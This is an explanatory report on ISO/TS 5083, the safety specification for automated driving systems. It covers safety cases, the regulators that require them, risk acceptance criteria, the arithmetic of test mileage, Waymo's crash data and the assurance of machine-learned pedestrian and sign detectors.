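# ISO/TS 5083: the safety specification for automated driving and its use as a model for AI safety arguments

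## What ISO/TS 5083 is and which standards it builds on

ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification on the safety of automated driving systems in road vehicles, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in April 2025. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task for a sustained period, including steering, braking, watching the road and deciding when to change lanes. The specification covers how to design such a system for safety, test it, look after it on the road, and show that it is safe with a structured argument called a safety case. Researchers have also proposed safety cases for general-purpose AI models, so the specification is of some interest outside the car industry.

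The full text runs to 158 pages, and ISO sells it for 227 Swiss francs. A free preview, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), contains the contents list, the foreword, the scope and most of the definitions, but not the wording of the individual requirements. According to the preview, the specification applies to road vehicles including trucks and buses, but not to motorcycles or mopeds. It exempts any system that was already in operation or under development when it was published, which includes every robotaxi that was carrying passengers in April 2025.

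### Level 3 and level 4

The specification covers level 3 and level 4 driving features. These levels belong to a scale from 0 to 5 that ISO shares with the engineering association SAE International. A feature is one function of the system, such as a motorway pilot or automated valet parking. Each feature has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which it is meant to work.

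The two levels differ in whether a person must take over when the system cannot continue, for instance because a sensor has failed or the car is about to leave its ODD. At level 3, a "fallback-ready user" must be able to drive and must respond when the system requests it. At level 4, the system itself must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop. Everyone on board is a passenger while the system is engaged, even the person behind the wheel. In an example from the preview, someone with a level 4 motorway feature is a driver before switching it on, a passenger while it is engaged, and a driver again after switching it off to leave the motorway. Level 5, a system that can drive wherever a human could, is outside the scope.

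### From white paper to technical specification

ISO issues a technical specification instead of a full International Standard when a subject is still developing or when ISO's members cannot yet agree on a standard. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. But a specification can still contain requirements, which anyone claiming to conform must meet, as well as recommendations, which allow alternatives.

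Most of the main clauses in ISO/TS 5083 start with objectives, then give requirements and recommendations, and end with "example solutions", which illustrate optional ways of doing the work. The clause on risk acceptance criteria (the tests of how much risk is low enough) has five example solutions. The numbered clauses end on page 38. Most of the document is illustrative material in eight informative annexes, which contain no requirements and run to page 151.

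Its predecessor, ISO/TR 4804:2020, was a technical report, a type of ISO document that informs and cannot set requirements. That report grew out of an industry white paper of July 2019, *Safety First for Automated Driving*, by eleven companies including Audi, BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu. The foreword to the 2025 specification lists five main changes from the report:

- a completely revised scope;
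- objectives and requirements in the normative clauses;
- a new presentation of the overall safety strategy, with a clearer account of what has to hold outside the ADS itself;
- connections to cybersecurity;
- revised annexes, with example applications and more on the safety of AI.

The most important change from the 2020 report is the addition of requirements. Developers could agree with that report or draw ideas from it, but it set no requirements that they could fail to meet.

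The 2025 edition may be short-lived. ISO moved it to the stage "to be revised" in December 2025, eight months after publication, and ISO's catalogue page still showed that stage in June 2026. The specification remains in print. The catalogue entries give no reason for the revision or date for the next edition.

### The division of labour with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Two older standards cover large parts of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which means protection against harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. For example, if a corroded connector disables a car's front radar at motorway speed, then under ISO 26262 the engineers should have foreseen this kind of failure, rated its danger, and built in a way to detect it and respond.

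ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means protection against harm from a system that has no fault but whose specification or performance is inadequate. For example, a camera may work as its maker intended, but when a white lorry crosses the road against a bright sky, the software classifies the side of the lorry as sky. The bright sky behind a pale vehicle is a triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes the inadequacy and can lead to harm. Engineers have to look for such conditions, then improve the system or restrict where it may drive.

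ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated vehicle and the people and organisations around it. Suppose a robotaxi has stopped after a minor collision, as it should. Every sensor works and the software has read the scene correctly. A firefighter needs to reach the passenger but does not know whether the car is about to drive off. An analysis of component faults and perception limits could easily miss this risk. The contents list of ISO/TS 5083 has headings for instructions to first responders, user training and the organisation of a robotaxi service, as well as for the design and testing of the ADS.

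David Ward, head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, says in *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed* that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 were originally developed with human-driven vehicles in mind. ISO 21448 has since been extended to automation levels 3 and 4, but the industry still lacked an agreed engineering standard for developing an ADS. HORIBA MIRA led the British delegation in the working group behind the specification and sells training and audits based on it, so its talk of a "landmark step" is less reliable than its account of the gap, which fits the specification's contents list.

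The specification supplements the older standards. It takes its definitions of fault, failure and harm from ISO 26262, sometimes with small changes. One clause covers applying other standards, and an annex lists them. "Harm" keeps its narrow meaning of physical injury or damage to people's health, so a robotaxi that only blocks a street for an hour has not caused harm under this definition.

ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 are also relevant. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. UL 4600, first issued in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, covers safety cases for autonomous products, including cars. It mostly lists topics that a safety case must address, and it does not set a general pass mark for the product's performance.

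### What a safety case is

Carmakers were familiar with safety cases before automated driving. ISO 26262 required one for functional safety, and MISRA, a consortium that writes guidelines for automotive software and safety, published guidance on that argument in 2019 and a structured argument for SOTIF in 2020. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from the same working group, addresses vehicles at levels 4 and 5.

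The preview of ISO/TS 5083 defines an ADS safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid claim" that the developer has built the vehicle to achieve safety for a given feature in a given environment. A safety case therefore covers one feature, such as a motorway pilot, in one set of conditions, rather than the car in general. The developer has to reopen the argument before offering the feature in other conditions, such as snow. The case must also cover the foreseeable ways someone might switch the feature on or off, including by accident.

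A safety case has three kinds of ingredient. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept, the evidence is what the developer has found out, and the argument is the reasoning from one to the other. An invented example for a level 4 motorway pilot:

- Claim: if the front radar fails, the car still comes to a safe stop.
- Argument: the system notices a dead radar at once, and the cameras and laser scanner can see an obstacle early enough to stop from the feature's top speed.
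- Evidence: results of track tests with the radar disconnected, and measurements of how far the cameras and scanner can see.

In a full safety case, this claim would be one of many, each supporting a broader claim above it, up to the claim that the vehicle is safe. The track tests may have been done badly, or they may be sound but fail to support the claim because they all took place in dry daylight and the feature is also meant for wet nights. A reviewer who checks only the test results will miss the second problem. Besides test reports, a safety case needs an argument that connects them to the claim.

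### Which regulators ask for one

ISO cannot require anyone to write a safety case, but regulators can. The most important step in that direction came in June 2026, when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for international vehicle rules, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on ADS. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written by lawyers at the firm Covington shortly before the vote, explains that the two share a technical foundation but differ in legal effect. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The European Union, Japan and South Korea belong to this system. The Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, each of which decides for itself whether to write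 it into national law.

Under both instruments, the manufacturer must present a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews it. This changes how governments approve vehicles. In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group described the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules.

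Manufacturers also have considerable discretion over how they measure test coverage. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs of the UN Regulation. They require the safety case to include the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind the manufacturer's judgement that its tests cover the ODD reasonably well. Assessors consider simulation, track and road results together. Foretellix expects the targets to vary between programmes, so each manufacturer has to propose and defend its own coverage criteria as well as its results.

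UN Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had put entry into force about a month after the June vote. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object, which points to entry into force at the end of January 2027. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object. Work on the details continues. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from the autumn of 2026 that identifies requirements in the regulation with no matching provision for assessing them. Its list of documents for the forum's November session also included guidance on the structure of the safety case.

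The European Union's own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles already require what is in substance a safety case. Besides passing tests, a manufacturer must supply documentation demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, in the relevant scenarios and throughout its lifetime.

The United States is further behind. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sought comments on the draft global rules in January 2026. Its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists the submission of a valid safety case among the rules' provisions. But a country that finds it cannot adopt the rules need only give notice and explain why. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in July, may include a chapter on the safety case, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

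Britain handles the safety standard and the safety case separately. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, and a draft went out for consultation in June 2026. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Statement is guidance for the minister who decides whether a vehicle may drive itself on British roads. It sets the standard at that of careful and competent human drivers and describes it through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The safety case comes in through the UN Regulation, which the department expects to use in type approval. The Statement was still a draft in late November 2026, when Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence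 in automated vehicle safety rules*, reported on a parliamentary debate about driverless vehicles. The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that the draft leaves out the competence of the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles, whereas ISO/TS 5083 has a heading for inspection, maintenance and repair.

When the Department for Transport asked earlier what developers should submit before deployment, most respondents named a safety case and test results. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft principles but calls for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Some respondents to the earlier exercise objected that the government relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases, without enough independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavourably with how the state licenses human drivers or regulates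 medicines. Their objection has force because the company seeking approval chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and, under the UN Regulation, proposes the coverage targets. A great deal therefore depends on whether the reviewer has the skill and access to find what is missing.

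## How to build the safety case for an automated vehicle

Clauses 6 to 9 of ISO/TS 5083 cover an automated vehicle from first definition to daily service. The developer defines the feature, sets a limit on risk, derives safety requirements, designs the system, states what the design assumes about people outside it, tests the result and monitors it on the road. This order comes from the contents list in ISO's preview.

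Published engineering papers show what such steps involve. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper came out a month before the specification, so it is a parallel case rather than an application of the specification. Its examples use simplified numbers.

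### The layers of the argument

One heading in the contents list refers to "a layered structure of an ADS safety case", and a later one says that layers help with verifying safety arguments, but neither defines the layers. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure that gives some idea of what they might be. Its top claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Below that, a product argument shows that the vehicle meets its risk limits, and a process argument shows that the organisation is capable of building such a vehicle. Evidence that the developer followed the relevant standards and laws supports the process argument. A separate "soundness argument" gives reasons to trust the rest, for example that independent reviewers have looked for flaws in it.

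The separation is useful because a company can have excellent procedures and still build a car that misses pedestrians at dusk.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the argument by time into requirements, verification and validation, and the period after deployment.

Teams need not follow the order of the clauses when writing the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), which cites the specification, criticises the habit of assembling the safety case just before release. A team that collects evidence first tends to build its argument around whatever evidence it has. The paper proposes starting with a general template, filling it in as the design develops, and continuing to revise it once the vehicle is in service.

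### Defining the feature

The safety case defines the feature and its operational design domain (ODD), and every later claim holds only within those limits. In an example from the BMW paper, a traffic-jam system works on German motorways day and night and in tunnels, but not in rain or roadworks. It also requires closed doors and fastened seat belts.

Narrowing the ODD is often the developer's most effective safety measure. In another of the BMW examples, automatic lane changes would have needed a failure rate that looked unrealistic with the planned sensors, so the engineers dropped lane changes from the product. If the target is to beat human drivers, though, narrowing the ODD can make the target stricter, because people may crash less often in the narrower conditions.

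A weak definition of the operational design domain (ODD) becomes apparent when the vehicle drives in conditions that the safety case does not cover. The 2026 paper by Loba and colleagues gives the example of a driverless truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The truck has to recognise that it has left its ODD and then come to a safe stop, which it will not do if its snowfall measurement is wrong.

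### Choosing a risk acceptance criterion

The broadest risk acceptance criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's moral standards in the given context. This works as a top claim, but nobody can measure it directly, so the developer needs more specific criteria to support it.

One option is to reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The developer keeps adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023) reports that UL 4600 and a British specification for automated vehicles both refer to this test. Under ALARP, a developer can't skip a cheap improvement just because the car already meets its target. But the test sets no numerical threshold, and the developer usually makes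 the first judgement of what is reasonable.

Another option is a positive risk balance, which means that the system causes less harm on average than human drivers would. Werling and colleagues apply it separately to each level of injury:

k × (injury rate of the system) < (injury rate of human drivers)

Here k is a safety factor greater than 1. In their example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of comparable driving, or 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per ten million hours. With k = 2, the system would have to stay below half that rate.

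People can still disagree widely about which drivers and crashes to count in a positive risk balance. BMW's method excludes collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. An average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, so it is a lower standard than a competent and careful driver. Cieslik and colleagues note that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains a model of such a driver.

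Other industries also use fixed limits. Minimum endogenous mortality, for instance, bases the limit on the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. In the BMW paper, this comes to one death per 100,000 users a year, or 2.5 per 100 million hours of use if each person uses the system for 400 hours a year.

These criteria can be used together, so that the human benchmark sets a minimum and ALARP requires further risk reduction where reasonably practicable. Test results may not reveal a bad choice of criterion. For example, people could still reject a car that meets its target if total deaths fell but deaths of child pedestrians rose.

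### Dividing the risk budget

The quantitative risk norm turns a general criterion into separate engineering targets. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) developed it because the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 is poorly suited to automated driving. That analysis starts from a list of driving situations and how often each occurs, but for an automated vehicle the list is practically endless and the frequencies depend on how the vehicle drives. Weak brakes are a hazard in a car whose driver expects full braking, but an automated system that detects weak brakes can slow down and keep a longer distance.

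The method therefore starts from outcomes:

1. Define classes of consequence, such as light injury, severe injury and death, and set a maximum frequency for each.
2. Sort every possible incident into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, for example by what the vehicle hits and how fast.
3. Estimate how often each type leads to each consequence.
4. Give each incident type a maximum frequency, so that the contributions to each class of consequence add up to less than its limit.

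If f(j,k) is the frequency with which incident type k leads to consequence j, and F(j) is the limit for that consequence, then f(j,1) + f(j,2) + … + f(j,n) < F(j) must hold for every j.

In the paper's example, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. A limit of 10 such collisions per billion hours would account for 7 of the light injuries and 3 of the moderate injuries allowed in that time. The safety requirement would then be to keep these collisions below that limit. If moderate injuries from all incident types exceed their allowed total, at least one type that contributes to them needs a lower limit, which makes the engineering harder.

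The claim to completeness holds for the list of incidents, but engineers may still miss situations that can cause those incidents. Warg and colleagues leave the search for these situations to the design stage. They also warn that the arithmetic alone would allow the whole fatality budget to be used up on children, since collisions with children are harder to avoid, and they reject that outcome. They expect some people to dislike a stated quota of deaths and injuries, but point out that existing standards already imply one.

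ISO/TS 5083 includes an optional example solution titled "Quantitative risk acceptance criterion and incident classification approach". Judging by the title, the example is this method or a closely related one.

### From requirements to design

BMW divides its budget among hazard scenarios instead of incident types. For a sudden event, the injury rate is the scenario's frequency, times the probability that the system responds wrongly, times the probability of a collision, times the probability of injury.

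Some risks are small enough to accept. In the paper's example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead about six times per billion hours, and one in ten of these accidents causes severe injury. That comes to about 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours even if the car does not react, so the engineers write no requirement for this case.

A vehicle stopped partly in the lane is a much bigger problem. The automated car meets one every 50 hours, and one collision in ten would be fatal. To stay within a limit of one death per billion hours, the system is therefore required to avoid these collisions, with at most one failure in two million encounters.

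No single sensor is likely to be that reliable, so the vehicle uses a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians the camera misses none, the radar misses one and the laser scanner misses two. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many.

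Multiplying the sensors' failure probabilities gives the probability that they all fail together only if the failures are independent. Dense fog could blind the camera and the laser scanner at once, which would make the calculated probability far too low. A missing requirement can be even harder to spot because every test passes until the neglected situation occurs. Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazard scenarios.

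### What the design assumes about people

About seven of the eleven pages in Clause 7 are a general explanation of matters outside the ADS, many of which concern people. For example, a level 3 feature relies on the user being awake.

Assumptions about how people will behave are part of the safety case and need their own evidence. The developer can train people to behave as the design requires, or change the design so that it depends less on their behavior. If an assumption is wrong, the vehicle's logs may still show no fault. For example, they may show that the vehicle sent its takeover request on time, even though the driver was asleep.

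Other assumptions are about injury. If the developer assumes that one collision in ten injures someone and the true figure is one in five, the injury rate will be twice the predicted rate even if the car drives exactly as designed. The contents list of ISO/TS 5083 includes an example solution for producing evidence on such assumptions.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether the system meets its stated requirements. For example, the car might have to detect pedestrians 50 metres away and locate them to within a metre. According to the BMW paper, no current perception system does this every time. The engineers therefore record how often and how badly the system misses the requirement, and use those figures in the risk calculation.

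Validation checks whether a system that meets its requirements is safe enough. In the blocked-lane example, the engineers simulated 100,000 encounters with varying speeds, detection distances and braking delays. The estimated rate of severe or fatal injuries was 1.1 per million hours, more than seven times the human benchmark for all scenarios combined. At higher speeds, all three sensors detected the obstacle later, so adding sensors had not removed the danger.

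Fleet data showed that the obstructing vehicles came from congested neighbouring lanes, so the engineers limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic beside it. This brought the risk within budget. They decided against braking on less evidence, which would have caused more false alarms, and against lowering the top speed, which would have made the feature much less useful.

### How many test miles it would take

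Why not simply drive the finished car until its record proves that it is safe? The following example is illustrative and does not come from ISO/TS 5083. Suppose the limit is one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, that chance must be at most 5%, which gives

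n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

The car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take 60 years to cover that distance. Even a car with a fatal crash rate of half the limit would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash.

Dividing the budget makes direct testing harder still:

| Type of fatal crash | Share of budget | Limit per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
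|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian or cyclist | 40% | 0.40 | 750 million |
| With another vehicle | 35% | 0.35 | 860 million |
| With a fixed object, or off the road | 15% | 0.15 | 2 billion |
| All others | 10% | 0.10 | 3 billion |

The same miles can count towards all four rows, but the smallest share still requires 3 billion miles. The calculation also assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same throughout, so strictly speaking, every software update would reset the count. Werling and colleagues call this problem the "Approval Trap".

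The solution is to break the claim into parts that different kinds of evidence can support. Suppose fleet data show that a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 10,000 miles, and that one in ten failures to respond is fatal. The fleet would have 10,000 such encounters in 100 million miles. The budget of 0.4 fatal crashes allows four failures, or one in 2,500 encounters. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 7,500 encounters without a failure, which a developer can produce with simulation and track tests. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses similar arithmetic to derive the maximum probability of impact in each encounter with a pedestrian.

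The saving depends on the simulated encounters resembling real ones and on both fleet figures being right. If pedestrians step out twice as often as assumed, the risk doubles and the 7,500 tests will not detect it. No single kind of evidence is enough on its own. Design evidence can reduce the amount of testing each sensor needs, simulation can supply rare encounters, and field data can check the assumptions behind both.

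### Monitoring and changes in operation

Clause 9 covers field monitoring, cybersecurity monitoring, change management, maintenance, and the handling of crashes. This part of the argument has to show that the claims made before release remain true.

A developer can test a particular claim with a safety performance indicator, which is a measured value with a threshold. For the driverless truck, Loba and colleagues suggest measuring how often it fails to detect snowfall, and the share of emergency manoeuvres that end in a safe stop. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the developer looks for the cause and may restrict the ODD, change the sensors or revise the argument. Changing the threshold is sometimes justified, but it is also the easiest way to remove a warning, so a reviewer should ask for the reasons.

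In an example from the BMW paper, a team analyses every emergency stop across the customer fleet around the clock. An unexpected cluster on one stretch of road can lead to an immediate local shutdown. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, by Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, describes how the vehicle itself can assess during the drive whether it is meeting its risk norm, given its own capability and the surrounding conditions.

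After a change to the vehicle or its operating conditions, the developer must decide how much of the old evidence still counts. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven without failure in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. In the paper's example, which assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less evidence. The method does not yet cover software updates, which are probably more important for a fleet that receives them regularly.

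### What Waymo's crash record can support

The best independent evidence from the road comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared the crash rate of Waymo's driverless cars with that of human drivers in the same areas and years.

Companies must report even minor crashes involving automated vehicles to the federal government, whereas statistics on human drivers' crashes come from police reports. To make the two comparable, researchers read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. According to Carrier Management (2026), 22% of 736 crashes met this standard. Waymo vehicles accounted for 89 of these, 64 of them in driverless operation.

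Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, as Collision Repair Mag notes. At the combined rate for the four cities, human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance.

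In a safety case, the study can support the claim that Waymo's cars in those years had fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than the average human driver on the roads studied. That is good evidence of a positive risk balance for common crashes. The evidence does not cover freeways, which the comparison left out, or later software and other companies' cars. It also does not show that Waymo matches a competent and careful driver, since the benchmark includes bad drivers.

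The study also provides little evidence about deaths. Even 50 million miles without a fatal crash would rule out only rates above about six per 100 million miles, which is six times the limit in the illustrative example.

Repeating the study will become harder as fleets grow. Teoh and colleagues call hand-coding crash descriptions unsustainable, and the report says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously, according to Claims Journal (2026). The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company had made enough mileage data available.

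## How to argue for the machine-learned parts

An engineer who writes software to stop a car when its radar fails can state exactly what the program should do, and a colleague can check the code against that statement. Neither step works for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, what every pedestrian looks like. Developers instead collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs mostly match the labels.

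*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes machine learning as approximation. An unknown function f gives the right label for every image, and training produces a function h that comes close to f. A single high-definition video frame contains over six million values, so even a huge dataset covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs. This dataset takes the place of a detailed specification. The learned function h differs from f on some inputs, and reading its weights does not reveal which ones. The safety case therefore has to show that the vehicle is safe despite these remaining errors.

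### Five principles of software assurance

Safety engineers commonly judge software against five principles. Each is harder to satisfy when the software is a trained model.

- Safety requirements must cover the ways in which the software can contribute to a hazard. With a trained model, the danger of an error depends heavily on the scene. As Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, point out, missing a pedestrian on the pavement may do no harm, while missing one in the car's path can be catastrophic. A plain error rate counts both the same.
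- Developers must preserve the intent of the requirements as they break them down. "Detect pedestrians" eventually becomes a set of labelled images, and if no image shows a wheelchair user, part of the intent has gone missing.
- The software must meet its requirements. Tests can only sample the inputs, and a good average can hide a group of inputs on which the model nearly always fails.
- Developers must find and control any hazardous behaviour that the software itself introduces. A reviewer can look for a dangerous branch in ordinary code, but a network has no such branch to find.
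- Confidence in all of this must match the risk. For ordinary software, engineers can measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the logic of the code. Those coverage measures do not carry over to neural networks.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, argue that developers have to close gaps in assurance before AI-based systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical ones. They look for the causes of these gaps in uncertainty about the safety argument itself.

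### Annex B and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/TS 5083 deals with AI mainly in Annex B, "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI) – Application to automated driving systems" (pages 48 to 64). Like the other annexes, it sets no requirements. *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards* (Ramesh, 2024), a set of General Motors slides about the drafts, describes it as an adaptation of ISO/PAS 8800 for automated driving. Its scope seems to have narrowed during drafting, since the draft title given in *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) also included cybersecurity. Public descriptions of the annex give no further detail, so ISO/PAS 8800 is the better guide to the method.

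ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) has separate clauses on the safety argument, the derivation of safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and operation. Hawkins's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025) lists many of the ISO document's requirements and applies them to a stop-sign detector. Every safety requirement on the model must trace to a requirement from the vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of error. If the model meets a requirement only for some inputs, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the wider system, who can add a safeguard or restrict the operational design domain (ODD).

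Developers must look for shortcomings in the dataset that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, and prevent or mitigate them. Each test of a component needs a pass mark. Testing must also give confidence that the system has no unintended functions, which is much harder than measuring performance on a known task.

The clause on safety arguments has headings for categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets alongside qualitative reasoning, and evaluating the finished argument. In the stop-sign example, the evidence includes a log of design decisions, checks on the data, and results from a separate verification dataset that people outside the development team compiled.

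The example also shows why someone has to evaluate the argument as well as the evidence. Hawkins derives three requirements from a tolerable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and other vehicle-level considerations: the model must detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and rarely report a sign that is not there. The developers replace all three with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Because this score combines missed signs, false detections and poor placement, a model could do well on placement and still miss too many signs. Hawkins therefore asks for a justification that the threshold satisfies all three requirements.

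The roughly 52,000 images are a weak point too, because they come from German roads and the car will drive in Britain. The example removes irrelevant German signs, but this does not add the British signs missing from the dataset.

### A pedestrian detector from claim to test data

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, follow a single claim all the way down to the data. Their car approaches a crossing at up to 60 km/h, in daylight, on British roads. The chain runs as follows:

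1. The vehicle must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.
2. The detector must therefore identify pedestrians on the crossing, or within a metre of it, when the car is still 50 metres away.
3. In a video sequence, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, and it must locate each one to within 50 cm.
4. The images for training and testing must cover the crossings, people, weather, distances and obstructed views that the car will meet in its ODD, and the labels must be accurate.

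The 50-metre figure is based on the distance needed for comfortable braking. The paper assumes that the car loses 20 km/h per second. Steady braking at that rate would take only 25 metres, so the requirement leaves some margin. It can allow for missed frames because the camera takes 30 images a second and the component that receives the detections ignores a change lasting a single frame.

Gauerhof and colleagues then checked a public dataset of street videos against these requirements. The camera's resolution and position were close enough to the car's, but the videos fell short in many other ways. They were recorded in North America and Eastern Europe, so they included no pelican crossings, the British type where pedestrians operate the traffic lights. They also showed no fog, nobody running or carrying an umbrella, and no people with disabilities. Most of the pedestrians were far less than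 50 metres away. A developer without written data requirements could have trained and tested on these videos and reported a single accuracy figure without noticing these gaps.

The trained network missed an average of 29% of pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, across detector settings that produce more or fewer false alarms. The miss rate was 8% for unobstructed pedestrians between 100 and 200 pixels tall, 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 62% for pedestrians who were more than three quarters hidden. Distant people look small, so the network probably performed worst at the distance that matters for braking. This was an experimental detector from 2020, and its error rates don't show how well current products perform.

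A much better network would not fix the weakest inference, which goes from an average miss rate over many pedestrians and images to a requirement about one pedestrian over a sequence of frames. A detector that misses 20% of pedestrians across a test set might miss every pedestrian in one frame out of five, which the car can tolerate. It might also miss the same person out of five in every frame, and the car could then hit that person. Misses in successive frames are unlikely to be independent, because a dark coat or poor light will still be there a thirtieth of a second later. The dataset tracks people from frame to frame, but Gauerhof and colleagues lacked the software pipeline to test detection over a sequence.

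Shahbeigi and colleagues address the same problem for a system that keeps a car in the centre of its lane. They start with the limit that the car may leave the safe area of the road at most once in 100 million hours. From this they derive a perception requirement that the error in the car's estimated sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, except with a very small probability. To allow for errors that persist from frame to frame, they assume the failure probability grows by 5% per frame. This gives a required accuracy of at least 0.973.

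The final requirement, however, is an accuracy of only 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors (11.1% instead of 2.7%). The paper justifies the lower figure by other safeguards in the vehicle and by offline test results, and leaves the full derivation to later work. Other safeguards may well make up for the extra errors, but a reviewer would need to see how much each contributes. The paper also accepts that no probability can cover a fault that certain inputs trigger every time. Developers have to remove such a fault, and if they find one in validation, they have to go back through the safety process.

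### Proposed remedies

Burton and colleagues say that their extensions to conventional methods, in combination, "may go some way to reducing" the gaps. One tool is a causal model of the environment, which sets out how conditions lead to errors. For example, low sun causes glare, which reduces contrast and makes a person in dark clothes hard to see. Engineers can use the model to choose combinations of conditions to test and to estimate how often they occur on the road. Like any list of hazards, though, the model is limited to what somebody has thought of.

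Developers can also make the test conditions worse until the model fails. In the stop-sign example, the chosen network stays above the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze is artificial, so the result supports a claim about real fog only if someone has shown how its levels correspond to fog conditions.

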